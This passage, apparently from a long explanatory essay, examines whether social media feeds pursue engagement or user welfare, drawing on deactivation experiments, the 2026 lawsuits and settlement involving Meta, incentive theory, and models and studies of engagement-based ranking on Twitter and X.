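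Musk later used the platform to campaign for Donald Trump and spent more than $250 million supporting his 2024 election effort. He may have expected political influence to benefit his other companies. In 2025 he merged X with his AI company, xAI, which trains its models on X's posts. But he knowingly gave up advertising revenue at X, so the platform's own profit can't have been his only objective.

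## Welfare: the case that platforms serve their users

Musk gave up revenue to pursue his own aims. Platform executives more often say they put the good of their users before revenue, as YouTube's Goodrow did in court. In this view, the two aims rarely conflict, because the company that serves its users best will also earn the most in the long run.

The argument has real force. Nobody has to open a free app, and a rival is a few taps away. A misleading headline can win a click today, but over several years people find out which services repay their time. A company that earns money for as long as someone stays therefore loses by treating her badly. In the simplest case,

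revenue from one user over time = monthly revenue / share of users who leave each month

If a user brings in $3 a month and 2% of users leave each month, she is worth $150 to the company. A change that raises monthly revenue per user by 10% but raises the share who leave each month to 2.5% reduces her value to $132. As long as people leave services that harm them, retention should follow welfare more closely than clicks or time spent do.

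A long experiment at Facebook supports this account. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the company changed its ranking formula for a random group of users by removing some of the terms that protect quality. The terms that mattered most were those against clickbait and "ad farms", sites that exist mainly to show advertisements. After a month, the group had seen about 0.4% more posts and was more active on most measures. After two years, it was less active than other users.

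The worse feed helped Facebook at first and hurt it later, as the platforms' defenders would predict. But a launch test of the usual length would have favoured the worse feed. The result also concerns junk that people tire of, whereas retention can't reveal harms that users don't notice, don't blame on the app, or would make worse by leaving.

### Three measures of welfare

Economists usually measure welfare by willingness to pay. Because most feeds are free, they ask how much money a person would accept to give one up. The answer covers everything the person values about the feed, including news and business contacts that don't make them happier. It is also in dollars, so economists can compare it with the company's revenue. But the person has to guess what life without the feed would be like, and the method gives more weight to people with more money.

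Psychologists more often ask people how happy or anxious they have felt, and compare those who use a service with those who have stopped. This requires no guessing, but it leaves out whatever people value besides their mood. Sgarro and Ramachandran (2025), in *It's Time to Rethink the Assumptions That Guide the Design of Tech*, add that someone who has adapted to poor internet access may report the same well-being as someone with much better access. Following the economist Amartya Sen, they would judge a platform by what it enables people to do, but they don't propose a way to measure this.

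Reflective preference is what a person says she wants after thinking about it, for example when asked whether a video was worth her time or whether she would rather an app did not exist. It can capture regret, which the other measures may miss. However, respondents give up nothing by answering, and their answers depend heavily on the wording of the question.

The three measures can give different results for the same person and all be accurate. A student might want $50 to give up an app for a month because her study group uses it, feel slightly calmer without it, and wish the group had never moved there from email.

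### Putting users' judgements into a feed

A ranking system can serve welfare only if someone measures welfare as a number. Companies do this by asking a small random sample of users about particular posts or videos. Random sampling avoids a bias in engagement data, most of which comes from a minority of very active people. Engineers then train a model on the answers to predict what every user would say about each candidate item. Five of the seven platforms at Cunningham and colleagues' workshop were already using such surveys.

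Engineers add the prediction to the scoring formula as another weighted term. In the invented feed from the first section, with a weight of 5 on replies, the political quarrel scores 0.60 and the guide to mending a tap scores 0.21. If engineers add 0.2 times the predicted survey rating, the guide scores 1.13 and the quarrel 1.06, so the guide moves to the top.

That example assumes engineers know the rating. In practice, one platform reported a correlation of only about 0.2 between its predictions and people's answers. If both follow a bell curve, showing only the 10% of items with the highest predictions would raise the average answer by 0.35 standard deviations, compared with 1.75 if the predictions were perfect.

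Survey answers also depend on the wording. People tend to answer 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, so YouTube has used a scale that runs from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding", with three favourable options between them. Platform staff also found that people answer differently when asked whether they like a post than when asked whether it is good for the world. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose the second question because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. If so, the survey served partly to justify demoting posts that managers already wanted to demote.

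Companies also use quality signals, which score an item regardless of who is looking at it. Google pays people to rate search results, and LinkedIn predicts whether a post shares knowledge or advice. These signals can correct for a problem Zuckerberg described in 2018, when he wrote that people engage more with posts close to the limit of what Facebook allows, even when they say afterwards that they don't like them.

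Facebook's tests suggest that users' judgements can improve a feed. In 2020 the company ranked political posts partly by whether users would call them worth their time, and views of misinformation fell by 12% over 15 days. In a later test, engineers trained a model on signals such as closing a post and used it to predict what people would dislike. Ratings of "worth your time" rose by 3.3%, and the prevalence of what Facebook called "viral inflammatory content" fell by 8–10%.

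Staff from several platforms told the workshop that at least one of their survey models was associated with higher long-term retention, although others were not. Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence of this link. If the staff are right, companies could please users and keep more of them by relying more on surveys. Cooper and Arnao, of the Knight-Georgetown Institute, explain that platforms put far more emphasis on predicted engagement than on surveys because engagement supplies much more data. None of the weights X published in August 2026 applies to a survey answer.

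Platforms find it much harder to build users' general well-being into a feed than their opinions of individual posts. Leaked documents cited by Cunningham and colleagues provide some of the evidence that Stray could not find on Facebook's change to "meaningful social interactions". Facebook surveyed 100,000 people, including some it had kept on the old ranking for six months, and found no difference in well-being between the two groups. In another test, the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction with the product rose by 0.5%.

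Workshop participants said that changes to ranking usually move broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. By a standard calculation, a company needs about 6,300 survey answers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05, and about 157,000 to detect one of 0.01. The largest platforms could collect that many, but not for every small change they test. Even a company that cared about well-being would therefore base most decisions on other measures.

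### What people must be paid to leave Facebook

In 2019 the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers put a price on free services by offering people money to give them up. They estimated that the median American Facebook user would need $48 to give up the site for a month. Estimates from later studies with different samples range from $49 to $100.

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025), in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, used the same method to test whether advertisements make Facebook less valuable. Since 2013 the company has kept advertisements out of the feeds of a random 0.5% of its users. In spring 2022 the researchers surveyed 53,083 people in 13 countries, some from this group and some who saw advertisements as usual. They offered each person a random sum between $5 and $100 to deactivate Facebook for a month, and the company later honoured the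 offer for some of those who accepted.

To find the median value, the researchers fitted a curve to people's answers. For each group it has the form

log odds of refusing = a + b × ln(offer)

b is negative because fewer people refuse larger offers. Half refuse when the right-hand side is zero, which happens at an offer of e^(−a/b). That offer was $31.04 for people who saw advertisements and $31.95 for those who didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The data are consistent with advertisements lowering the value by about $3 or raising it by a little over $1.

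On this measure, users get far more out of Facebook than the company does. Facebook earned an average of $3.18 a month from each user at the time, about a tenth of what the median user would need to be paid to leave. In the United States and Canada it earned $16.10, while the median American in the survey wanted $49.

The experiment also shows why time spent is a poor measure of welfare. People who saw advertisements spent 9.4% less time on Facebook but valued it about as much. Either the lost minutes were worth little to them, or the advertisements had benefits that made up for the loss.

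The valuations are less certain than the comparison between the two groups. Only about 4% of people who saw the invitation answered the question about the offer. Facebook then emailed real offers to 381 people who had said they would accept, but only 170 accepted, and 113 stayed away for the full month. Some of those who didn't accept probably missed the email. Others may have realised that they wanted more money, in which case the survey underestimated Facebook's value. Five of the seven researchers worked at Meta at the time. The team also notes that the experiment compares individuals, so it can't show what Facebook would be like if nobody saw advertisements.

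### Mood after leaving

People can demand a high price to leave a platform and still feel better once they have left. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid Americans to deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. The median participant had valued a month of access at about $100. Yet those who left reported higher well-being, spent more time with friends and family, and held less polarised political views, although they knew less about the news.

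After the experiment, these people used Facebook less and put a lower value on it. This is a problem for willingness to pay as a measure, because it suggests they had overestimated what they would lose. Alternatively, a month away may have changed their habits and tastes, so that both valuations were accurate when they gave them.

Two members of that team later led a much larger study with Meta before the 2020 presidential election. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users for *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*. They offered 27% of the users $150 to stay away for six weeks, and the rest $25 to stay away for only the first week. Because everyone deactivated for at least a week, the people who stayed away longer had less reason to guess that the researchers expected them to feel better.

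At the end, participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious. A combined index improved by 0.060 standard deviations for those who left Facebook and by 0.041 for those who left Instagram. The Facebook effect would move a typical person from the 50th percentile of the index to about the 52nd. By comparison, the average psychological treatment in one large review had an effect of 0.27 standard deviations. The Instagram result was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the many outcomes they had tested.

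The effects may be larger than average for some groups. Women aged 18 to 24 improved by 0.111 standard deviations after leaving Instagram, while the effect of leaving Facebook came mainly from people over 35. The researchers had not planned these comparisons, so later studies would need to confirm the results.

Tracking software on some participants' phones showed that people who left Instagram spent all the time they saved on other apps, and those who left Facebook spent about three-quarters of it that way. The study therefore mostly compares Facebook and Instagram with services such as TikTok and YouTube, rather than with time off the phone. It also included only people willing to leave for $25 a week, which excluded those who valued the platforms most.

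Even so, both studies are evidence against the simplest version of the platforms' case, that people stay because the service makes them feel better. The studies don't rule out other benefits. They also don't show how people would feel if their friends left too, because most of each participant's friends stayed.

### When users would pay for everyone to leave

In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) asked more than 1,000 American college students about this last possibility. They first asked users how much money they would need to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else kept using it. They then asked how much users would need if all the other participants at their university had been offered money to deactivate too. Finally, they asked each student how much they would pay, or need to be paid, for all participants at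 their university, including themselves, to deactivate together.

The researchers used random draws to decide which choices to carry out and at what price, so students had no reason to exaggerate. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) gives the average answers from current users.

| Four-week deactivation | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, while others stay | Needs $55 | Needs $47 |
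| After the others have been asked to leave | Needs $39 | Needs $37 |
| Together with the others | **Would pay $24** | **Would pay $6** |

About 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would have paid for everyone to leave. When the researchers included students who didn't use the platforms, the average payment rose to $43 for TikTok and $9 for Instagram.

The first and last rows differ because they compare using the app with different alternatives. Suppose a student's welfare is zero when nobody on campus uses TikTok. Then

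value of staying = welfare as a user − welfare if she alone leaves

value of TikTok existing = welfare as a user − 0

For the average user, the second value is −$24, which is also her welfare as a user. The first value is $55, so her welfare if she left alone would be −24 − 55 = −$79. She stays because being $24 worse off with TikTok is better than being $79 worse off as the only one without it. A study that measured only the effect of leaving alone would record a benefit of $55, even though on these figures TikTok harms her.

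The same problem may affect the $31 that Facebook users wanted in the advertising experiment, since part of that sum could be compensation for being left out. It matters less for the comparison between people who did and didn't see advertisements, because both groups would have been left out.

Among users who would have preferred the platform not to exist, 76% on Instagram and 40% on TikTok gave fear of missing out as their main reason for staying. The researchers also ran the experiment with map apps, to check whether students simply disliked technology companies or other people's use of phones. Students put a clearly positive value on those apps existing, and only 5% said they would prefer a world without them.

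### How far the trap extends

Students are not typical users, and older people may care less about missing out. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users who started the survey agreed to take part in the deactivation study. Instagram is also so common on American campuses that the first version of the paper, by Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023), included only 25 non-users.

Students may also have doubted that a mass deactivation would happen, since it depended on recruiting two-thirds of their university. On average, they gave the Instagram deactivation about a 45% chance. Those who thought it more likely valued Instagram's existence even less, so doubt probably made the trap look smaller than it is.

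A more serious doubt is whether people's willingness to pay for a shared four-week break reflects their views on whether a platform should exist. Although 60% of TikTok users would have paid for the break, only 33% said they would prefer to live in a world without TikTok. Someone might welcome a month off during exams and still want the app back afterwards. For Instagram, 46% would have paid but 57% preferred a world without it, so this can't fully explain the difference between the two answers.

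The middle row of the table is also puzzling. If students use TikTok mainly because others do, they should need little money to leave once the others have gone, yet they still wanted $39. Some may have expected many of the others to refuse. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that people may also enjoy having something that others lack. The last question may also have led students to think about what would be good for their campus rather than for themselves. The map experiment makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, because few people think maps are bad for a campus.

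Bursztyn and colleagues favour restricting features that make people afraid of missing out. They don't conclude that governments should close the platforms to adults, since many students in their sample benefited from using them. Some of the researchers founded Nomo, a company that organises shared breaks from social media, so they have a commercial interest in the problem.

Even a smaller trap would weaken the claim that users leave a harmful service. It would also give a company a reason to make life worse for non-users, because that raises demand without improving the product. Bursztyn and colleagues cite TikTok, which hides comments from people without accounts, and X, which hides full threads from them. These restrictions may have other purposes, such as getting visitors to register so that the company can show them more relevant posts.

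Competition might solve the problem if people could move to a better service together. Cooper and Arnao argue that social media users seldom do, because they join the platform their friends use even if they prefer another's design. TikTok did grow rapidly, but they argue that this led YouTube and Instagram to copy a more effective way of predicting engagement, rather than compete on what users would value on reflection. The student experiment supports their argument, since the gap between the payment users wanted for quitting on their own and the value they placed on the platform's existence was larger for TikTok, the newcomer, than for Instagram.

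## Whether stated goals match the goals pursued

Executives at Meta and YouTube say they want people to get value from their services and don't aim to increase the time people spend on them. In 2026 several American courts compared such statements with internal documents. Most of the evidence concerns Meta. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had told Congress that he did not give Instagram's team "goals around increasing the amount of time that people spend".

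### Time goals before and after 2017

The first trial took place in Los Angeles. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman called Kaley in court, had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, and said the two services had damaged her mental health. According to the Daily Journal's *Zuckerberg defends Instagram policies in first bellwether social media addiction trial* (2026), her lawyer, Mark Lanier, confronted Zuckerberg with his statement to Congress and then showed jurors company documents about the time users spent on its services.

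In a 2015 email, Zuckerberg set a goal of increasing the time users spend by 12% in 2016, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg faces families in court over Meta's social media harm accusations*, which relies on The Wall Street Journal. Some reports spread the increase over three years, which would mean less than 4% a year. A 2016 email gave Instagram's overall goal as "teen time spent". That email became an exhibit in a later trial in Oakland, according to The Next Web's *'The young ones are the best ones'*.

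These emails prove that Meta once had goals for time spent, but they don't contradict what Zuckerberg told Congress, because he spoke in the present tense and first testified there in 2018. *'That's not what we're trying to do'* (Lee, 2026) reports that, in a deposition for a case in New Mexico, he agreed that time spent had been "one of the major engagement goals" and said that the company had focused on other metrics since some point in 2017. Facebook's estimate that it cut 50 million hours a day from video viewing in late 2017 fits this account.

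A later document is harder to reconcile with Zuckerberg's statement that he had dropped time goals. Instagram's internal "milestones" had daily use rising from 40 minutes per user in 2023 to 46 minutes in 2026. The Daily Journal describes these figures as projections, while IBTimes UK calls the first a target and the second a plan. If they were targets, Instagram still had time goals years after that statement.

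### Meta's defence

Zuckerberg denied that the milestones reflected an effort to maximise scrolling. A company may forecast how much people will use its product to decide how many servers to buy and estimate how much advertising space it will have available. It can forecast 46 minutes of use without making that a target for its staff.

Zuckerberg also described time spent as a "proxy" for whether people find Instagram valuable, on the assumption that people do more of something if it is useful to them. Even if that is true, it doesn't follow that something people do more of is useful to them, and time spent is only a good proxy for value if this is also true. Lanier asked whether addiction could also make people use something more. Zuckerberg said it could, but that he didn't think this applied to Instagram.

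The proxy argument also weakens the distinction between seeking value and seeking time. A team that pursues value but judges its success mainly by minutes spent will make nearly the same decisions as a team told to increase minutes. Zuckerberg's account describes a different objective only if the company has another measure of value and sometimes follows it even when time spent falls.

Zuckerberg told the jury that teenagers bring in less than 1% of Meta's advertising revenue. Meta's total revenue in 2025 was $201 billion, so their share would be at most about $2 billion. That gives the company little reason to harm them for this year's profit, but teenagers may be worth much more to it later. For example, a user who joined at 13 might bring in $1 a month until she turned 18, and then $16 a month, about what Facebook earned per user in the United States and Canada in 2022. By the age of 33,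 she would have brought in $60 before turning 18 and $2,880 afterwards. Some staff did think about recruiting users early, and wrote in a 2018 memo quoted by IBTimes UK that to "win big with teens" the company had to "bring them in as tweens".

Zuckerberg argued more broadly that he did not care about the next quarter and that Meta would do well only if people had a good experience. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, likewise said that profiting from decisions that are bad for people's well-being is not good for the company in the long run (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026, *Zuckerberg on whether addictive things get used more*). This is the usual form of the welfare theory, and it covers only harms that eventually drive people away.

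### A former director's evidence

Arturo Béjar, an engineering director at Meta until 2015, returned as a contractor from 2019 to 2021 to study teenagers' well-being on Instagram. He testified against the company in Oakland in August. Claims Journal's *Zuckerberg Encouraged Growth Over Child Safety, Ex-Meta Executive Testifies at Trial* (2026) reports that he accused Zuckerberg of fostering a culture that put growth and engagement ahead of safety. Béjar said that product changes happened only on Zuckerberg's orders, but that when Zuckerberg made something a priority, "mountains move in months". If so, Meta's failure to fix a known problem is better evidence of its priorities than it would be at a company that struggled to make changes.

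Béjar's most specific example was a tool that encourages people to take a break, which Meta presented as a key part of its defence. He called it "designed to fail", because users have to switch it on and can easily ignore the reminders. A company can truthfully say that such a tool helps people limit their time, while losing almost no viewing because few people use it. How many people switched it on, and what happened in any test that made it the default, would be better evidence than the tool's existence.

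Under cross-examination, Béjar acknowledged that Meta employed hundreds of people on safety, some of whom he considered well qualified. He had not worked directly with Zuckerberg during his second period at the company and, as a contractor, had lacked access to some resources. His evidence is therefore stronger on what Meta built than on why its leaders chose it. Jurors also heard Meta researcher Elena Davis read from her own report that the company could give Facebook "less potential to be habit-forming". The report is evidence that somebody at Meta had identified an alternative, but not that managers tested it and rejected it because it reduced use.

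### The verdicts and the settlement

| Date in 2026 | Case | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| March | New Mexico against Meta, on child safety | Jury orders $375 million |
| 25 March | Kaley against Meta and YouTube, Los Angeles | Jury awards $6 million |
| August | New Mexico against Meta, on child safety | Judge adds $567 million and orders changes to the platforms |
| 26 August | Nearly all the other states against Meta | Settlement of $12.2 billion to $17.1 billion, with design changes |
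| 21 October | New Mexico against Meta, on privacy and other promises | Judge orders $25 billion |

In Los Angeles, the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent by ten votes to two. It awarded Kaley $3 million in compensation, 70% of it from Meta, and another $3 million in punitive damages. Two jurors told reporters that Zuckerberg's testimony "didn't sit well with us" and that he seemed to change parts of it, according to the Daily Journal's *Landmark verdict targets social media design, awards $6 million* (2026). The judge refused requests for a new trial in June. Meta and YouTube both appealed in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

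Meta settled with the states just over a week into the Oakland trial. The company must limit users under 18 to two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram combined, interrupt them after 15 minutes of continuous use and again after 60 and 90 minutes in a day, and block their access from midnight to 6 a.m., according to *Attorney General Ellison secures sweeping measures from Meta to protect children* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). Parents can lift the time limit and the night block. *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) adds that Meta may not show teenagers the number of likes on posts or offer them filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. The judge has approved the settlement, according to AEI's *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*.

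Most of these terms restrict how long teenagers can use the feed and leave Meta much freer to decide what the feed optimises for. Meta must offer teenagers a feed in reverse chronological order, limited to accounts they follow or are connected with, and ask them every 90 days whether they want it. But Zweifel-Keegan points out in *A view from DC* that a New York law goes further by making such a feed the default unless a parent agrees otherwise. The settlement also leaves in place infinite scroll, one of the features the Los Angeles jury had considered.

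About $5 billion of the settlement money depends on rival services accepting similar terms. If they do, Meta's daily limit for teenagers would fall to one hour. In a letter quoted in IAPP's *Meta, US attorneys general reach multibillion-dollar settlement*, Meta argued that the protections would be "truly effective" only if TikTok and YouTube adopted them too. Allcott and colleagues found that people who left Instagram spent the saved time on other apps, which supports this argument. But Meta would want the same condition if it cared only about its share of teenagers' attention, so its insistence on the condition doesn't show whether it aimed to protect them.

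### What courts can establish about an objective

A company is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care, so Meta could have been negligent whether it was pursuing engagement, profit or even its users' welfare. The Los Angeles jury also found malice, but in California this can mean a conscious disregard for people's safety, without any intention to hurt them. The verdict therefore supports the claim that the companies knew of a danger and accepted it. It doesn't show what they were trying to increase, or how much of it they would have given up to make the services safer.

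The jury was also judging harm to one person, and the companies argued that Kaley's difficulties began at home before she used either service. A different jury could reject her claim that Instagram made her ill and still believe that Instagram pursued viewing time. A platform could also harm someone badly through a feature its engineers built for another purpose.

The settlement is weaker evidence still. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing. The trial ended before the judge ruled on liability. The states were seeking about $200 billion, so on expected cost alone, settling for $12.2 billion was worthwhile if Meta faced more than about a 6% chance of losing that much (12.2/200 = 0.061). This calculation leaves out legal fees, the ten-year payment period and the cost of the design changes,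 but it shows that an innocent company might also have settled.

New Mexico's October ruling deals more directly with the gap between what a company says and what it does, though on a different subject. A jury had found that Meta wilfully misled Facebook users about matters including their data, misinformation and hate speech, and Judge Francis Mathew then set the penalty. *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026) reports that Mathew pointed to 26 deceptive statements over more than 11 years, and found that the company continued to make promises after its own employees warned that it could not keep them. After the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained Facebook users' data, the company promised to tell people when apps misused their information, but it notified users of two apps out of thousands.

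The judge also quoted an email in which Zuckerberg wrote that users should get a chance to change their privacy settings, "but obviously don't encourage it". Such an email can reveal an objective because it records what an executive wanted when he thought only colleagues would read it. Meta argued that the state had not shown that anyone in New Mexico saw the statements, relied on them or suffered harm. That matters for the penalty but has little bearing on whether the statements were accurate. New Mexico's attorney general expects Meta to appeal.

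### How a gap can arise without a lie

A company may pursue something other than its stated goal even if every executive is sincere. The management scholar Steven Kerr described this problem in 1975 in *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*. Universities, for example, hope that professors will teach well but reward them mainly for research. Professors can respond to those rewards without deceiving anyone, and a university president who praises good teaching may mean it.

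The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991) why better incentives may not solve the problem. In their model, a worker divides her effort between several tasks, and her employer can measure some of them better than others. A bonus for a well-measured task makes her work harder on it but also draws effort away from the rest.

An invented team shows how large the loss can be. It can spend its weeks increasing viewing time (a) or making users more satisfied (b), and the company values the result at

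value = √a + √b

On a fixed salary, the team works ten weeks, splits them equally between the two kinds of work and produces √5 + √5 = 4.47. The company then offers a bonus based only on viewing time. If the team doesn't mind which work it does, it will put all its effort into viewing time. Working 11 weeks, it produces √11 = 3.32, so the company gets less of what it values even though the team works harder and viewing time has increased. The team would have to work 20 weeks to match its original output.

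Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer may do better paying a fixed salary when it can't measure an important part of the job. By that reasoning, Zuckerberg's decision to stop giving teams goals for time spent was sensible. But dropping a goal changes little if promotions still go to people whose launches increased use. Determining whether that happened at Meta would require evidence about its pay and performance reviews, which Zuckerberg's testimony about team goals doesn't provide.

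Launch reviews can have the same effect without any bonus. Tests detect small changes in viewing time far more easily than small changes in satisfaction. Suppose Instagram releases 40 changes over three years, each of which raises viewing time by 0.35% and lowers satisfaction by 0.01 standard deviations. Each passes review because the test detects the rise in viewing time but not the fall in satisfaction. Together they raise viewing time by 15%, from 40 minutes to 46, and lower satisfaction by 0.4 standard deviations. Every manager could still truthfully tell Congress that nobody had set a goal for viewing time.

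These numbers are invented, and in practice some changes would raise satisfaction. Companies can also measure the total effect of the changes by keeping a holdback group of users on the old version. About 100 survey answers from each group would be enough to detect a difference of 0.4 standard deviations. A company that measures long-term satisfaction and ignores the result can no longer blame the gap on poor measurement.

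Forecasts can gradually turn into targets. If managers budget for 46 minutes of use and get only 43, they ask what went wrong, and teams look for ways to close the gap. The forecast then works as a target, whatever it is called. Google's "code yellow" of 2019 began similarly, when search revenue fell short of plan. The best test of whether Instagram's milestones were forecasts is therefore what its managers did when use fell below them.

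Executives may also not see the evidence against their own claims. In Oakland, a lawyer for the states asked Mosseri whether Meta's lawyers had recommended keeping sensitive research from him. He said this would surprise him and he had never encouraged staff to bring him less information, according to ABC News' *Instagram executive takes the stand in Meta trial* (2026). If staff did filter what he saw, he could have been sincere but wrong when he described Instagram's effects. The company would still be responsible for keeping him uninformed.

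### Records that would settle the question

The most useful records would be launch decisions in which time and satisfaction moved in opposite directions, provided the company had measured both.

With a few hundred such decisions, a researcher could estimate the rate at which the company exchanges one for the other:

log odds of release = a + b × change in time + c × change in satisfaction + d × change in revenue

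The ratio c/b gives the percentage of viewing time that the company will give up for one more point of satisfaction. If b is 0.8 and c is 0.4, the company values a point of satisfaction at half a percent of viewing time. If c is close to zero, satisfaction has almost no influence on releases beyond its effect on the other measures. Including revenue helps distinguish a company that wants viewing time for its own sake from one that wants the advertising income.

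The records would have to include the changes that managers rejected, which a list of releases leaves out. One example is the stronger model for demoting posts that were "bad for the world", which Facebook passed over for a weaker one. The records would still miss ideas that nobody proposed because everyone expected a refusal. A handful of leaked examples can't establish how much of one goal platforms usually give up for another, because people tend to leak the most damaging ones.

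The settlement lets one outsider, an independent auditor, examine Meta's raw data, internal documents and communications, and question its staff. But the auditor is there to check whether Meta has made the agreed changes, not to find out what its ranking system is for. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a group that works on the design of social platforms, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states would apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. The public will get summaries of the findings, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026).

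When a teenager reaches the two-hour limit, a parent can allow more time, but only for a set period such as a day or a week. Meta will have to design the screen where parents make that choice, and it could A/B test the wording as it does with other features. If one version led parents to grant fewer extensions and left families more satisfied, Meta's choice of which version to release would be direct evidence of what it was pursuing.

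## Whether engagement reveals what users want

Zuckerberg's claim that time spent is a proxy for value relies on revealed preference, the inference that people want what they choose. The welfare view needs some version of this inference, because platforms have far more records of what people do than of what they think about it afterwards. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) argues that a company relying on this inference can make people worse off even if it cares only about their welfare.

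"The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want" compares a platform to a party host. A guest eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips, and the host refills it, although the guest was hoping someone would take it away. Refilling a bowl of salad would have been fine. The host can see which food is in the bowl, but a platform's engineers may know only that people keep using the platform. The platform in the model wants its user to be as well off as possible, so greed can't explain why it gives users more of what they wish they could stop consuming.

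### An impulsive self and a reflective self

In the model, a user views items one at a time and has two selves, one impulsive and one reflective. Each item appeals to her impulsive self with probability p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call the "moreishness" of the content. When an item appeals to that self, she goes on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Otherwise, her reflective self decides whether to continue.

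The reflective self gets an average value of v from each item while she is still interested. After each item her interest continues with probability q, and once it ends, further items are worth nothing to her. Every item also costs her W, the value of what she could have been doing instead. On average she is interested for 1/(1 − q) items, and her impulsive self then keeps her there for another p/(1 − p). This gives

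items per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net gain per visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, knowing that she may stay too long, and stays away if the expected gain is negative. The platform can observe how many items she views, but not what she gains from them.

Suppose v is 3 and W is 1.

| Content | q | p | Items per visit | Net gain |
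|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| More moreish still | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| Very moreish | 0.8 | 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| Slightly beyond that | 0.8 | 0.92 | 0 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 8/9 | 0 | 9 | **18** |

Two of these changes lengthen the visit from five items to nine. One reduces the user's gain from 10 to 6 and the other raises it to 18, but an A/B test that measured only visit length would score them the same.

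If engineers keep making the content more moreish, each test looks like a success until the user suddenly quits. In the model, she quits when p, the content's moreishness, passes about 0.91, because a visit is then no longer worth making. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to going "cold turkey", and note that people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often among the heaviest users.

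Removing everything moreish would also be a mistake if the same qualities make content better. Suppose v is 3 + p instead of 3. The user is then best off when p is about 0.55, where she views about six items and gains 11.5. Visits are longest when p is about 0.94, where she views almost 20 items and gains nothing.

Engagement can mislead even when the user has no impulsive self. If each item is worth only 1.5 but q is 0.9, she views ten items and gains 5, half of what she gained from five better items. This could happen if a platform replaced one short instructional video with a long series. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that engagement is a good guide when no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable.

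The model shows that a well-meaning platform can fail in this way, but not how often platforms do. It assumes that users accurately predict what a visit will be worth, and it leaves out habit formation. Someone who underestimates how impulsive she will be might keep visiting even when it leaves her worse off, so the company wouldn't get even the late warning of her leaving. The acknowledgements list YouTube's Goodrow for his feedback, so the argument had reached at least one senior engineer by 2022.

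### What Twitter users said they wanted

If people's choices reveal what they want, people should say they want the posts that an engagement ranking picks for them. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person. The study also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts that person followed, and participants rated both sets in random order.

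The tweets that engagement ranking chose expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility to political opponents (0.24). They made readers angrier (0.27) and lowered their opinion of the other political side (0.17). They also made readers slightly happier (0.12), so the ranking favoured emotional tweets in general, not only unpleasant ones.

For each tweet, participants also said whether they wanted to see others like it. Overall, they slightly preferred the tweets chosen by the engagement ranking, by 0.06 standard deviations, but for political tweets they preferred the chronological feed, by 0.18 standard deviations. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with engagement ranking, so for political tweets the company's measure of success conflicted with what users said they wanted. The evidence for a conflict is much weaker for all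 other tweets taken together.

Milli and colleagues also built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets that person most wanted to see, out of about 20 collected. These tweets were less angry and less partisan than those chosen by the engagement ranking, and they made readers happier. But the feed was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. It had fewer attacks on the reader's own side but about as many on the reader's opponents. Readers' opinions of the two sides did not differ significantly from their opinions after reading the tweets chosen by the engagement ranking.

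A small adjustment reduced this side effect. Participants could answer only "yes", "indifferent" or "no", so many tweets tied. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, hostile tweets became much rarer and readers did not see more from their own side. A platform would have far more than 20 tweets to choose from, so it might find civil posts from opponents that readers would welcome.

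The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. They judged individual tweets at one point in time, which may not reflect what they would want from a feed over several months. Even the chronological feed partly reflected engagement ranking, because people often follow accounts that the ranking has shown them.

### Values in X's feed

*Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the feed with users' broader values. In September and October 2024, the researchers collected the feeds of 715 American users of X, who also completed a questionnaire on 19 values, such as tradition, caring and tolerance. They used a language model to label the values each post expressed, then estimated which values made X more likely to promote a post from an account the user followed.

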